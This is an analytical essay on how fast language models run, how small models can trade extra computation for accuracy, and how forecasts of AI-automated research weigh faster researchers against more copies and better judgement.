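A small model given many steps can compete with a larger model given few, just as an old chess engine can compete with a new one given enough extra time. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* found that a small model could beat one 14 times larger using the same total computation, but only on questions the small model already answered correctly some of the time.

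Yang and colleagues more recently compared the low-cost DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with Claude Opus 5.5. With extra computation, Flash wrote three answers to each mathematics or programming problem, or four plans for each app or command-line task, and then chose one. It could use up to four times the tokens allowed for a single attempt. The table shows accuracy and average cost per task.

| Task | Flash, one attempt | Flash, extra computation | Opus 5.5, one attempt |
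|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 76.7% ($0.05) | 86.7% ($0.18) | 95.0% ($0.10) |
| Programming problems | 99.0% ($0.01) | 96.0% ($0.08) | 93.0% ($0.03) |
| Multi-step tasks in apps | 48.7% ($0.02) | 50.6% ($0.03) | 92.5% ($0.10) |
| Command-line tasks | 10.0% ($0.31) | 10.0% ($0.44) | 43.3% ($1.93) |

In mathematics, extra computation closed more than half of the gap, but Flash then cost about 70% more than Opus and was still less accurate. On the app tasks, it closed almost none of the gap, but Flash used only slightly more computation there than in a single attempt, so this isn't a full test of what four times the computation could do. Having Flash review its progress every two steps reduced its accuracy on the app tasks to 34.4%. Price is also an unreliable measure of ability, since Flash beat Opus at programming without any help.

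Comparing models from the same family holds more of the training constant. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) compared models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. The larger model scored 64.3% with a single chain of thought. The smaller one scored lower even when several copies worked together and used more total computation, though compressing the models to save memory may have harmed the smaller model more than the larger one. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* found that, among models that handle both images and text, the smallest gained the most and sometimes overtook larger ones.

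Whether more computation can make up for a model's small size seems to depend more on what the model lacks than on how small it is. In *Generalizing Test-time Compute-optimal Scaling as an Optimizable Graph* (2025), three 3-billion-parameter models working together were a better choice than a single 8-billion-parameter model for mathematics problems, but a worse one for a test of general knowledge. A model can sometimes work out a missing step in a calculation by trying again, but if it doesn't know the date of an obscure treaty, it has to look it up, however fast it runs.

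## How fast language models can run

In 2026, the fastest versions of leading language models generate up to about 750 tokens a second, roughly ten times as many as the ordinary versions. This is about 90 times as fast as people think in words by one estimate, and 8 times by another. Both ratios are far smaller than the ten-million-fold gap between a processor's clock rate and a neuron's firing rate.

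### From clock cycles to tokens

Ege Erdil explained in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024) that a single clock cycle is too short for a chip to do anything useful. NVIDIA's A100, a graphics processor (GPU) sold for AI, runs at 1.41 billion cycles a second. Reading from its nearest memory takes about 30 cycles, and from the next nearest, 200 to 350. Even the smallest matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a neural network, takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 cycles. A multiplication large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds.

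A language model has to do many of these multiplications in order, layer by layer. Erdil assumes about 100 layers with two dependent multiplications each, which gives

200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token

or 50 tokens a second. Each token therefore takes about 28 million clock cycles. The GPU can work on many requests during the same 20 milliseconds, but that raises only its throughput.

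The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt got a much shorter time in 2022. He estimated that a large cluster of A100s could do each multiplication in 4 to 5 microseconds. A model with 160 dependent multiplications would need about 0.7 milliseconds per token and could write about 1,400 tokens a second.

Almost all of this 28-fold difference comes from the time per multiplication. Erdil's 100 microseconds is the time one GPU takes to do a large multiplication. Steinhardt splits each multiplication across 512 to 2,048 GPUs, so each does very little work, and assumes that they can exchange results within a microsecond or two. At Erdil's own minimum of 4.5 microseconds per multiplication, 200 multiplications would take 0.9 milliseconds, close to Steinhardt's answer. They disagree mainly over whether anyone can split the work across so many GPUs without the GPUs spending most of their time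 waiting for each other.

### Trading throughput for speed

Steinhardt's model also shows what extra speed should cost. Suppose each GPU holds a square block of the model's parameters, m numbers on each side, and applies it to a batch of m requests at once. It then does about m³ operations but moves only about m² numbers in and out. If m is small, the GPU spends most of its time waiting for data. The smallest block that keeps it busy has a side of about R, where R is the number of operations the GPU can do in the time it takes to move one byte. If the GPU does C operations a second and the model has L layers, then, ignoring constant factors,

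time per token ≈ L × R³ / C

The width of the network doesn't appear in the formula, because engineers can spread a wider network over more GPUs.

If we divide both the block's side and the batch size by k, each GPU has 1/k³ as much arithmetic to do and 1/k² as much data to move. Moving data is now the bottleneck, so each step takes 1/k² of the time. The GPU does 1/k³ of the work in that time, so its utilisation falls to 1/k of what it was. Halving utilisation (k = 2) therefore makes each chain of reasoning four times as fast.

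In his forecast *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), Steinhardt writes that the hardware that runs k³ copies of a model could instead run one copy k² times as fast. With k = 5, the hardware for 125 copies could run one copy 25 times as fast, but total output would fall to a fifth. A model that normally ran at 5 times human speed could then run at 125 times human speed.

Splitting the work more finely doesn't shorten the time signals take to travel between chips, though. Steinhardt's A100 estimate is roughly 3 microseconds of work and 1.5 microseconds of delay per multiplication. The table applies the k² rule to the work, keeps the delay fixed and assumes the chips do nothing while they wait.

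| k | Speed-up with no delay | Speed-up with delay | Output per chip with delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | 2.0 times | 1/4 |
| 5 | 25 times | 2.8 times | 1/45 |
| 10 | 100 times | 2.9 times | 1/340 |

Steinhardt acknowledged that delays would eventually dominate, but on these figures they dominate almost immediately. His example of 125 times human speed is still possible because his baseline for human speed is slow. By his conversion, 5 times human speed is 42 tokens a second and 125 times is about 1,040, less than the 1,400 he thought a cluster of A100s could reach.

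### Why adding GPUs stops helping

Erdil later built a more detailed model at the research group Epoch AI that includes these delays (*Inference economics of language models*, 2025). After each multiplication, the GPUs have to combine their partial results. Adding GPUs shortens the time needed to read the language model's parameters from memory but lengthens the time needed to combine the results.

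The table applies a simplified version of Erdil's model to Llama 3 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, running on NVIDIA's H100 GPUs. The first row is hypothetical because one H100 doesn't have enough memory to hold Llama 3 70B.

| GPUs | Communicating, per token | Reading parameters, per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 ms | 42.4 ms | 24 |
| 8 | 1.2 ms | 5.3 ms | 154 |
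| 26 | 2.6 ms | 1.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 5.8 ms | 0.4 ms | 162 |

Even with an unlimited budget, the best number of GPUs is about 26. The fastest company serving this model on NVIDIA chips in 2024 reached about 150 tokens a second, so the estimate is reasonable.

In this model, the minimum time per token depends only on the cube root of memory speed. Groq's chips read their memory about 24 times as fast as an H100, so they should generate tokens about 2.9 times as fast. In practice, Groq was two to three times as fast as the best service on NVIDIA hardware. Erdil estimates that each GPU generation leading up to the H100 increased tokens per second by only about 25% at a given cost per token.

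Software can avoid some of the waiting. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, then replaces that one with its own. If it accepts each token with probability 0.8, a five-token draft produces about 3.4 tokens per pass on average. The acceptance rule gives every possible output the same probability as if the large model had written it alone, so the extra speed doesn't reduce quality. Erdil estimates that speculative decoding can halve the time per token at the same cost.

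### Fast modes and specialised chips

Specialised chips have gone well beyond Erdil's limit for GPUs. Cerebras makes a chip 57 times the size of an H100, with 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory, so much less data has to travel between chips. The programmer Simon Willison reports on his blog that Cerebras ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at 450 tokens a second in August 2024 and about 2,000 two months later.

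Leading laboratories now sell fast versions of their best models too. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol runs on Cerebras chips 11 times as fast as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with no loss of quality. This implies a speed of about 68 tokens a second for Fable 5. General-purpose GPUs have also improved. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) reports that OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, runs up to eight times as fast in Ultrafast mode as in standard mode on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips.

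Some products sold for their speed are different models from the ones they resemble, as the table shows.

| Product | Speed | Is it the same model? |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 turbo (August 2025) | 40 tokens a second, up from 10 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 fast mode (February 2026) | 2.5 times standard | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast (August 2026) | Up to 750 tokens a second | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast (October 2026) | Up to 8 times standard | Yes |
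| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark (February 2026) | 1,000 tokens a second, later over 1,200 | No, a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Llama 3.1 8B on Taalas chips (February 2026) | 17,000 tokens a second | A small 2024 model, with its parameters stored less precisely |

Willison asked both Codex-Spark and the full GPT-5.3-Codex to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. Spark finished much sooner, but it drew an orange duck merged with the bicycle. One drawing is weak evidence, but it illustrates why we can't infer how fast the full model can run from a smaller model's speed.

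Speed usually costs extra. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25 per million output tokens in standard mode and $150 in fast mode, six times as much for 2.5 times the speed. Under the k² rule, that speed-up should have raised costs by only about 60%. Kimi K2 turbo was four times as fast for twice the price, as the rule predicts, but that was a launch price due to double a month later. Prices depend on demand as well as cost, so they aren't a proper test of the rule. Erdil found that the speeds companies offered in 2024 made sense if doubling the speed made each token about eight times as valuable to customers. On that estimate, Anthropic's premium would be well worth paying, though much of the value may come from people disliking the wait.

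At 750 tokens a second, one copy of a model writes 2.7 million tokens an hour. An hour of continuous writing would cost $54 at GPT 5.6 Sol's standard price of $20 per million output tokens, which reflects a cut announced in *20% price reduction for GPT 5.6 Sol* (VeitB, 2026). GPT-6 Astra's standard price is $50 per million, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*.

Speeds also change with demand. A commenter on Steinhardt's forecast noted that one version of GPT-4 ran at about 3,000 tokens a minute shortly after its release and at about 1,200 later. A single measurement can therefore differ from the speed the hardware allows by a factor of two or more.

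### Writing many tokens at once

Diffusion language models gain speed by predicting many tokens at once instead of one at a time. The model starts with a blank for every token, predicts all the blanks at once and keeps some of the predictions. It then predicts the remaining blanks again, using the tokens it has kept. If it keeps another tenth of the tokens after each pass, it finishes in ten passes, however long the text is.

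Willison measured Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion at 857 tokens a second in 2025. Google said it performed as well as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, one of the company's cheapest models, at five times the speed. In June 2026, Gemini Diffusion's open successor, DiffusionGemma, produced 2,409 tokens for Willison in 4.4 seconds, or about 550 a second.

These figures overstate serial speed. A 1,000-token answer generated in ten passes involves far fewer dependent steps than one generated in 1,000 passes, and the theoretical results on chain of thought suggest that the number of dependent steps limits which problems a model can solve. A diffusion model may produce a web page quickly and still have no advantage on a long calculation. Speculative decoding doesn't have this drawback, because the large model still checks each token based on all the earlier ones.

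### Converting tokens to human speed

To compare models with people, Steinhardt collected estimates of human speed in words per minute. People think in flashes of a few words, and one study estimated their speed at 380 words a minute counting only those words, or about 4,200 when they are expanded into full sentences. Steinhardt chose 380 because it was close to reading and listening speeds. He assumed four tokens for every three words, which gives about 500 tokens a minute.

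The table applies the same conversion to the two speeds that Er's comparison implies. The typing speed comes from the discussion under Erdil's 2024 post.

| Human activity | Words per minute | Model at 68 tokens a second | Model at 750 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing quickly | 60 | 51 times as fast | 560 times |
| Speaking | 160 | 19 times | 210 times |
| Reading | 300 | 10 times | 110 times |
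| Thinking, in flashes of words | 380 | 8 times | 89 times |
| Thinking, expanded into sentences | 4,200 | 0.7 times | 8 times |

Steinhardt suspected that two tokens per word might be more realistic, which would reduce every multiple of human speed by a third. His median forecast for 2030 was 5 times human speed, with a 50% chance of between 0.5 and 20 times. By his measure, ordinary models have already passed the median, and the fast modes are far above the range.

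Erdil's 2024 post instead compares computing power. It estimates that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, while a large model needs 10^11 to 10^12 operations per token, so the brain's computing power would be enough to run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. Erdil concludes that there is "no meaningful sense" in which the models of the time thought faster than people. By this measure, even a model running at 750 tokens a second is slower than a human.

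But that is a comparison of throughput. The brain does most of its operations in parallel, and Bostrom estimates that it can do little more than a hundred in sequence per second. A model that generates 750 tokens a second, with 200 sequential multiplications per token, does 150,000 in sequence per second, over 1,000 times as many. The model is therefore slower than a person or 1,000 times as fast depending on whether we count total operations, words or sequential steps, and none of these measures how much a step accomplishes.

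Models also differ in how many tokens they need. GPT-6 Astra, at its highest setting, used 42 million tokens on Artificial Analysis's set of tests, while the median for the models it was compared with was 62 million. At the same number of tokens per second, it would finish in about two-thirds of the time. A person may solve part of a problem by picturing it, without using words. The most useful comparison is how long a model and a person take to do the same task equally well, though this will vary by task.

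### Better tokens usually take longer

Erdil also argued that tokens per second can't be judged separately from quality. A model with fewer layers writes faster because it does less work on each token, but its output is usually worse. In April 2023, Steinhardt's team measured GPT-3.5 at 1,200 words a minute and the more capable GPT-4 at 370. As a rule of thumb from Erdil's later work, the speed of models that use all their parameters on every token falls with the square root of their size, so a model 100 times as large runs at about a tenth of the speed. Stockfish's developers made a similar trade when they accepted a slower search for better evaluation.

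Better hardware and software can make models both faster and more capable. Claude Fable 5 writes about 68 tokens a second, roughly eight times as fast as GPT-4 did in April 2023, and is a far better model. But at any given time, developers can use these improvements to run a larger model at the same speed or the same model faster. If they keep choosing larger models, serial speed will rise more slowly than the hardware allows.

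Specialised hardware could run models much faster still. In the discussion under Erdil's 2024 post, an engineer who works on AI chips proposed giving every connection in a network its own circuit. For a model with 175 billion parameters, this would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100, but the engineer estimated that it could run about a million times as fast as the brain. A reply pointed out that signals would have to cross the silicon. For a much larger network with 10^15 connections, the chip would cover about two square kilometres, and the speed of light would limit a single clock for the whole chip to about 300,000 cycles a second. The engineer answered that thousands of separate chips could each keep their own fast clock. That would help throughput, but the time signals take to pass between chips would still delay each token.

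The writer Gwern suggests in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* (2025) that a programming task that took a fast model 1.5 seconds might eventually take 10 milliseconds. Some methods, such as better cooling and chips with the model wired in, would speed up the model without changing it. Others would remove parts of the model or train a smaller one to imitate it. To recover the quality lost through these changes, Gwern suggests running ten or so small copies in parallel and picking the best answer, which works only when there is a reliable way to pick it.

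Gwern also points out that speed can replace intelligence in some contests. A robot hand with a high-speed camera can win every game of rock-paper-scissors by seeing which shape a person is forming and countering it in time. It doesn't have to predict the person's move because it can react before their hand finishes moving.

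## How takeoff forecasts trade speed against copies and ability

An AI company with a fixed stock of chips can run many automated researchers slowly or fewer of them fast. It can also run a larger model, which usually does better work but leaves room for fewer copies. A simple formula helps compare these choices:

research pace = s × N^λ × q

Here s is how fast each researcher works compared with a person, N is the number of copies and q is the quality of their work. The parallelisation exponent, λ, determines how much extra researchers add. Doubling the research pace takes twice as many researchers if λ is 1 and four times as many if λ is 0.5. One person of ordinary ability has a research pace of 1.

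### When fewer, faster researchers win

Suppose λ is 0.4. A million copies working at human speed have a pace of 1,000,000^0.4, or about 250. A thousand copies at 100 times human speed have a pace of 100 × 1,000^0.4, or about 1,600. The fast team takes a tenth as many steps in total but progresses about six times as fast, because a smaller team duplicates much less work.

Switching to the fast team multiplies the pace by 100 because its members think faster, and divides it by 1,000^λ because there are fewer of them. The two effects cancel when λ is 2/3, and above that the slow team makes faster progress.

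| λ | A million copies at human speed | A thousand copies at 100 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 63 | 790 |
| 0.4 | 250 | 1,600 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 3,200 |
| 2/3 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.8 | 63,000 | 25,000 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |

This example uses Steinhardt's k² rule for trading copies for speed, but a company may have to give up more copies for the same speedup. Claude Opus 4.6's fast mode ran 2.5 times as fast at six times the price per token, so a copy writing continuously cost 15 times as much per hour. At those prices, buying speed is better than buying copies only if λ is below about 0.34.

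### What each term assumes

The formula makes research pace proportional to speed. That would be right if everything the researchers depend on sped up with them, but it overestimates the pace if they have to wait for experiments or if only part of their work speeds up. METR (2026) considers researchers who spend half their time coding and get eight times as much code written with AI. If the rest of their work doesn't speed up, METR's model multiplies their research output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. This assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, such as planning. If each project needed a fixed amount of both, their output would rise only 1.8 times.

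A single value of λ implies that every doubling of the workforce raises the pace of research by the same proportion, from ten researchers to ten million. It also implies that the penalty on numbers doesn't apply to speed, but many economic models apply it to both. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, takes the usual approach of adding up all research output and raising the total to the power λ, so a copy that works 100 times as fast counts as 100 copies. With λ at 0.4, the thousand fast copies would then have a pace of only 100, less than that of the million slow ones.

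The right version depends on why extra research effort brings diminishing returns. If researchers duplicate each other's work because they can't see each other's results in time, a fast researcher avoids much of the problem by finishing one step before choosing the next. If they have run out of good ideas to try this year, working faster helps no more than adding people.

Quality enters the formula as another multiplier, so a team that is twice as good makes the same discoveries in half the time. With λ at 0.4, one researcher who is 10 times as good can do the work of about 316 ordinary ones. Tadepalli objects to this kind of substitution because the standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The formula has the same flaw, because it can't represent an idea that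 the students would never have.

### Copies and speeds in named forecasts

*From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, gives some of the largest numbers. He expected tens of millions of GPUs to be available by 2027, enough to generate about a trillion tokens an hour at 2024 prices. If people think at 100 tokens a minute, as he assumed, that would match the output of about 200 million people, or 100 million if half the GPUs ran experiments instead. At Steinhardt's figure of 500 tokens a minute, the 100 million would fall to 20 million.

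Aschenbrenner also suggested using the k² rule to run a million copies at about 100 times human speed instead of more copies at 5 times. A million seems too many, because if the 100 million human-equivalents are 20 million copies running at 5 times human speed, the rule leaves about 160,000 fast copies. But he expected the automated researchers to find large efficiency gains soon afterwards, which would allow 100 million copies at 100 times human speed. He still forecast that algorithmic progress would become only about 10 times as fast, mainly because the researchers would have limited computing power for experiments.

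Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, emphasizes copies. It forecasts that within a few years the computing power used to train a leading model will be enough to run many millions of copies, assuming that companies use efficiency gains to run more copies rather than faster ones. As a rough estimate, the time AI software takes to double in efficiency might then fall from about six months to one or two.

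The assumption about how companies use efficiency gains could decide whether progress accelerates. In Forethought's toy model, one AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so the first doubling takes two months. The same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, they finish it in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. But this assumes that λ is 1, so that two researchers write twice as many papers as one. If λ is 0.5, they write only 1.4 papers a month, the second doubling takes 2.1 months, and progress slows down.

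If the company instead used its efficiency gain to make one researcher work twice as fast, the second doubling would take 1.5 months, whatever the value of λ. Under the k² rule, the same gain would make the researcher only 1.6 times as fast, and the doubling would take 1.9 months, so progress would still speed up, but only slightly.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gives more detailed numbers for the scenario AI 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the leading company to have the equivalent of 10 million H100s in 2027. The company could use 5% of them to run 200,000 automated researchers at about 400 tokens a second. They treat these as equivalent to 50,000 researchers that finish tasks 30 times as fast as the best people. The factor of 30 is for task completion, not thinking speed. By Steinhardt's conversion, 400 tokens a second is about 48 times the speed of human thought.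 OpenAI's fastest service already generates nearly twice as many tokens a second.

To estimate the effect on software progress, Kokotajlo and Lifland changed one thing at a time.

| Change | Effect on the pace of progress |
|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times as fast | 7 times |
| 30 times as many researchers | 3 times (90% interval 1.5 to 6) |
| Everyone is as good as the best researcher | 2.5 times (1.25 to 5) |
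| Copies think too much alike | 0.25 to 0.95 times |
| All of these together | 26 times (8 to 139) |

A threefold gain from 30 times as many researchers implies a λ of about 0.32. A sevenfold gain from a 30-fold speed-up means progress grows roughly as speed to the power 0.57. Speed also has diminishing returns here because the researchers get no extra computing power to match.

These estimates rest on guesses and small informal surveys. A different breakdown of the same scenario gave a multiplier of 417, which Kokotajlo and Lifland set aside because it felt too high. In another survey, five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined having 30 copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. They estimated how much faster AI capabilities would then improve, with individual estimates ranging from 1.5 to 20 times and averaging about 5.

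The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the successor to the AI 2027 forecasts, defines its milestones by the jobs that AI can take over. For example, an "Automated Coder" can replace a company's entire coding staff, using whatever combination of speed and copies that takes. The model's default λ for coding is about 0.5, so 100 times as much parallel labour counts as a tenfold speed-up.

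### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

Few people have reliable intuitions about researchers who think 50 times as fast as they do. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) suggest starting with a company whose researchers are slower. They compare three imaginary companies with the same total computing power.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
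|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All at today's median | Like today's companies after rapid hiring | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company in the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company with 200,000 AI researchers that each work 50 times as fast as a person. A factor of three comes from working around the clock, so each AI researcher is about 17 times as fast per hour worked. Some of that hourly advantage comes from better coordination and from handing easy tasks to weaker models.

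Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves in its week. They argue that if losing that much time, staff and talent makes a company at least 10 times slower, gaining a similar amount should make it at least 10 times faster. Their best guess for AutomatedCorp is about 20 times faster. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be hopeless but AutomatedCorp would barely beat NormalCorp has to explain why the losses would matter so much more than the gains.

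Extra staff may help less as a company grows. SlowCorp has 800 people, a fifth of NormalCorp's 4,000, while AutomatedCorp has 200,000, 50 times as many as NormalCorp. These two differences in size have about the same effect if λ, the exponent on staff numbers, is 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 people and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000, since 5^0.7 and 50^0.3 are both a little over 3. With these values, AutomatedCorp's extra staff are worth about a threefold speed-up, much less than the 50-fold increase in working time.

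Even so, the formula gives much larger gains than Greenblatt and Lifland or the other forecasters expect. Including quality, which the table leaves out, would widen the gap.

| Forecast | Increase in researchers | Speed | Gain by the formula, with λ at 0.4 | Gain forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Over 100,000 times | 100 times | Over 10,000 times | 10 times |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | 30 times | 30 times | 120 times | 25 times |
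| Greenblatt and Lifland | 50 times | 50 times | 240 times | About 20 times |

All three forecasts assume that limited computing power slows the researchers down. The forecasters disagree much less about the result than about the number of researchers, which suggests that they rely heavily on their judgement of how much faster AI research could plausibly go.

The comparison with SlowCorp works only if gains and losses are roughly symmetrical. They are if progress grows as a fixed power of research labour, but other simple rules give very different results. Suppose researchers spend half their time thinking and half waiting for results, and can't do both at once. Thinking 50 times more slowly would make each project take about 25 times as long, while thinking 50 times faster would only cut the time by about half.

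Greenblatt and Lifland answer this kind of objection by imagining aliens who are 50 times slower than people. The aliens could use the same reasoning to conclude, wrongly, that faster researchers would hardly help them. People have no special reason to think that the gains run out at human speed. This is a good argument against assuming a limit without evidence. But people can observe how researchers spend their time and what delays them, and Greenblatt and Lifland accept that such evidence could show that the human case differs from the aliens' case.

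The most persuasive objection in the discussion under *Slow corporations* is that companies have adapted to their current mix of people and chips. SlowCorp has 625,000 H100s per researcher, and one person has no good way to use that many with existing methods. If researchers had always been slow, the industry would have automated more of its experiments and learned to finish large training runs in a day. SlowCorp would do much better in that world, so part of its failure comes from the sudden change and is weak evidence about speed. AutomatedCorp would also face a sudden change, but it would have 50 years of working time to adapt. The commenter who raised this objection couldn't say how fast progress would be in a world adapted to SlowCorp, so the comparison gives little indication of how large the gain from speed would be.

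One commenter doubted the value of extra staff, writing that a thousand AI research groups might produce the same 20 insights 50 times over. The commenter thought a tenfold gain more likely than a 20-fold one. Someone replied that even if λ were 0.4, about the most pessimistic value they had seen, 50 times the staff would give a fivefold speed-up, and AutomatedCorp's researchers would still be 50 times as fast.

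Another commenter suggested modelling research as a tree of discoveries in which some must come before others. Extra staff can do little if the tree is narrow and deep, because each discovery depends on the last. If it is wide, they can work on many branches at once or find a way around a slow one. This would replace a guess about λ with a guess about something researchers could study, though the reply favoured estimates from economics and from how AI companies divide up their work today.

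### A ceiling on useful copies

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that there is a limit to how much adding researchers can speed up progress. Any formula with a fixed λ above zero implies that there is no such limit. But no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over.

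Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, therefore proposes that there is a ceiling on how much research effort a field can use at once. The ceiling depends on what he calls parallelisation technology, the tools and methods for dividing work among people or AIs, coordinating it and combining the results. An accurate simulator of the factory would raise the ceiling by letting engineers test many changes at once, and so would better software for managing teams of AI agents. Trammell thinks fields have usually been short of researchers rather than ways to use them, but that automation could reverse this.

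He describes three possible outcomes in a field where AI progress supplies ever more AI researchers:

- If parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, progress accelerates as it does in standard models.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than technology as a whole, progress still accelerates, but less sharply.
- If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but doesn't make it keep rising.

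Forethought's toy model can illustrate these outcomes. In the model, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last and doubles the number of researchers. If there are already more researchers than the field can use, the ceiling determines how many papers they write.

| Growth in the ceiling with each doubling of efficiency | Time each doubling takes, compared with the last |
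|---|---|
| 2 times | 75% |
| 1.7 times | 88% |
| 1.5 times | 100% |
| 1.2 times | 125% |

In the last row, progress slows even though the supply of researchers keeps doubling. We can't use historical data on how fast AI software improves to determine which row applies, because human researchers have probably never come close to the ceiling. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much progress they make in a fixed time. The forecasts above don't use any measurements of this kind.

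AIs doing research may be easier to coordinate than human researchers. New copies can start with everything the others know and can share code and results without years of training. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling a lot, but only once. He also points out that copies of today's models share biases. In his example, quantum mechanics might have developed more slowly with a hundred Einsteins than with one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

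A limit on how many copies are useful makes speed more valuable. Suppose a field can use only 10,000 researchers at once. With λ at 0.4, a million copies at human speed then have a pace of about 40 instead of 250, because 990,000 of them add nothing. The thousand copies at 100 times human speed are below the limit and keep their pace of 1,600, so their advantage grows from about six times to 40 times. Even with λ at 1, the faster copies would have a pace of 100,000, compared with 10,000 for the million.

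This holds only if the ceiling is a limit on how many researchers can work at once. If it comes from the fixed time that factory tests take, faster thinkers will reach it too. Trammell doesn't model speed separately, but he says that extra computing power only lets researchers run more experiments in parallel, and that shortening each experiment requires advances such as faster chips.

### Speed or better judgement

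AI Futures Project expects better judgement, rather than faster thinking or more copies, to drive most of any intelligence explosion. It models this judgement as a separate skill called "research taste", the ability to choose research directions, pick experiments and learn from the results. Once a company's coding is fast and cheap, computing power limits how many experiments it can run, so further gains must come from learning more from each one. AI Futures Project therefore criticises an earlier model by Davidson and Tom Houlden for converting all progress into numbers of parallel workers, a unit it considers much less natural than taste.

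The evidence that taste matters so much is thin. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind to compare a company where everyone was as good as its best employee with one where everyone was at the median. The median answer was that the first company would do research 6.25 times as fast, with better choice of experiments accounting for a factor of 3.25. With λ at 0.4, a company would need about 100 times the staff to get the same speedup. Kokotajlo and Lifland also guess that the best possible taste would be worth at least 1,000 times as much as that of the best people. They offer little support beyond seeing no sign that the benefits run out among top researchers.

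Forethought also considers new capabilities much more important than doing the same things with less computation. It notes that most of AI's growing economic value has come from new abilities, and that developers are usually more excited about a more capable model than a cheaper one. This is reasonable evidence about what customers will pay for, but weaker evidence about research, where a company may already have a good enough model and want its results sooner.

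The case for speed is strongest at the start of takeoff. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's breakdown, a 30-fold speed-up contributes more than either a 30-fold increase in staff or a workforce of top researchers, even after they allow for limited computing power. A company can also buy speed as soon as it has a capable model, but it has to discover how to improve the model's judgement.

The same forecast later depends almost entirely on quality. Its next milestone is an AI far better at research than any person, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250. Both milestones include the same 30-fold increases in speed and number of copies, so the whole tenfold gain comes from better researchers. The two views conflict less than they seem to, since speed could produce most of the early acceleration while quality produces most of the rest.

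AI Futures Project is less confident than its predecessor that quality alone would keep progress accelerating. If only taste improves, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes 20% longer than the last under its median settings, though doublings get faster in 38% of its simulations. The outcome depends on whether taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find.

Tadepalli's model instead divides progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much useful work it does per unit of computing power on those tasks. More copies, faster copies and better work on a task that AI can already do all count as efficiency. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more tasks. In this model, progress on fixed hardware keeps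 accelerating only if both improve fast enough.

Tadepalli compares growth in AI's efficiency and capability with growth in research effort, so that a ratio above 1 is enough for acceleration. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives a ratio of 1.07. The ratio for capability is 3.45, based on METR's time horizons and an estimate of how research work divides between short and long tasks. Efficiency had the lower ratio in 80% of simulations, and both ratios were high enough in 49%. These results suggest that AI is learning to do new research tasks quickly enough, and that there is more doubt about how much work each chip can do. They don't show that research taste is unimportant, because better taste on a task that AI can already do would raise efficiency.

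A company can trade speed against quality, although the formula treats the two as independent. Forethought warns that the first AI able to do all of a researcher's job might need thousands of seconds of thought to match one second of an expert's. Ten million copies would then do only as much work as a few thousand people, and each would be far slower than a person, even if it wrote quickly. Later gains in efficiency would shorten that time or allow more thought at the same speed.

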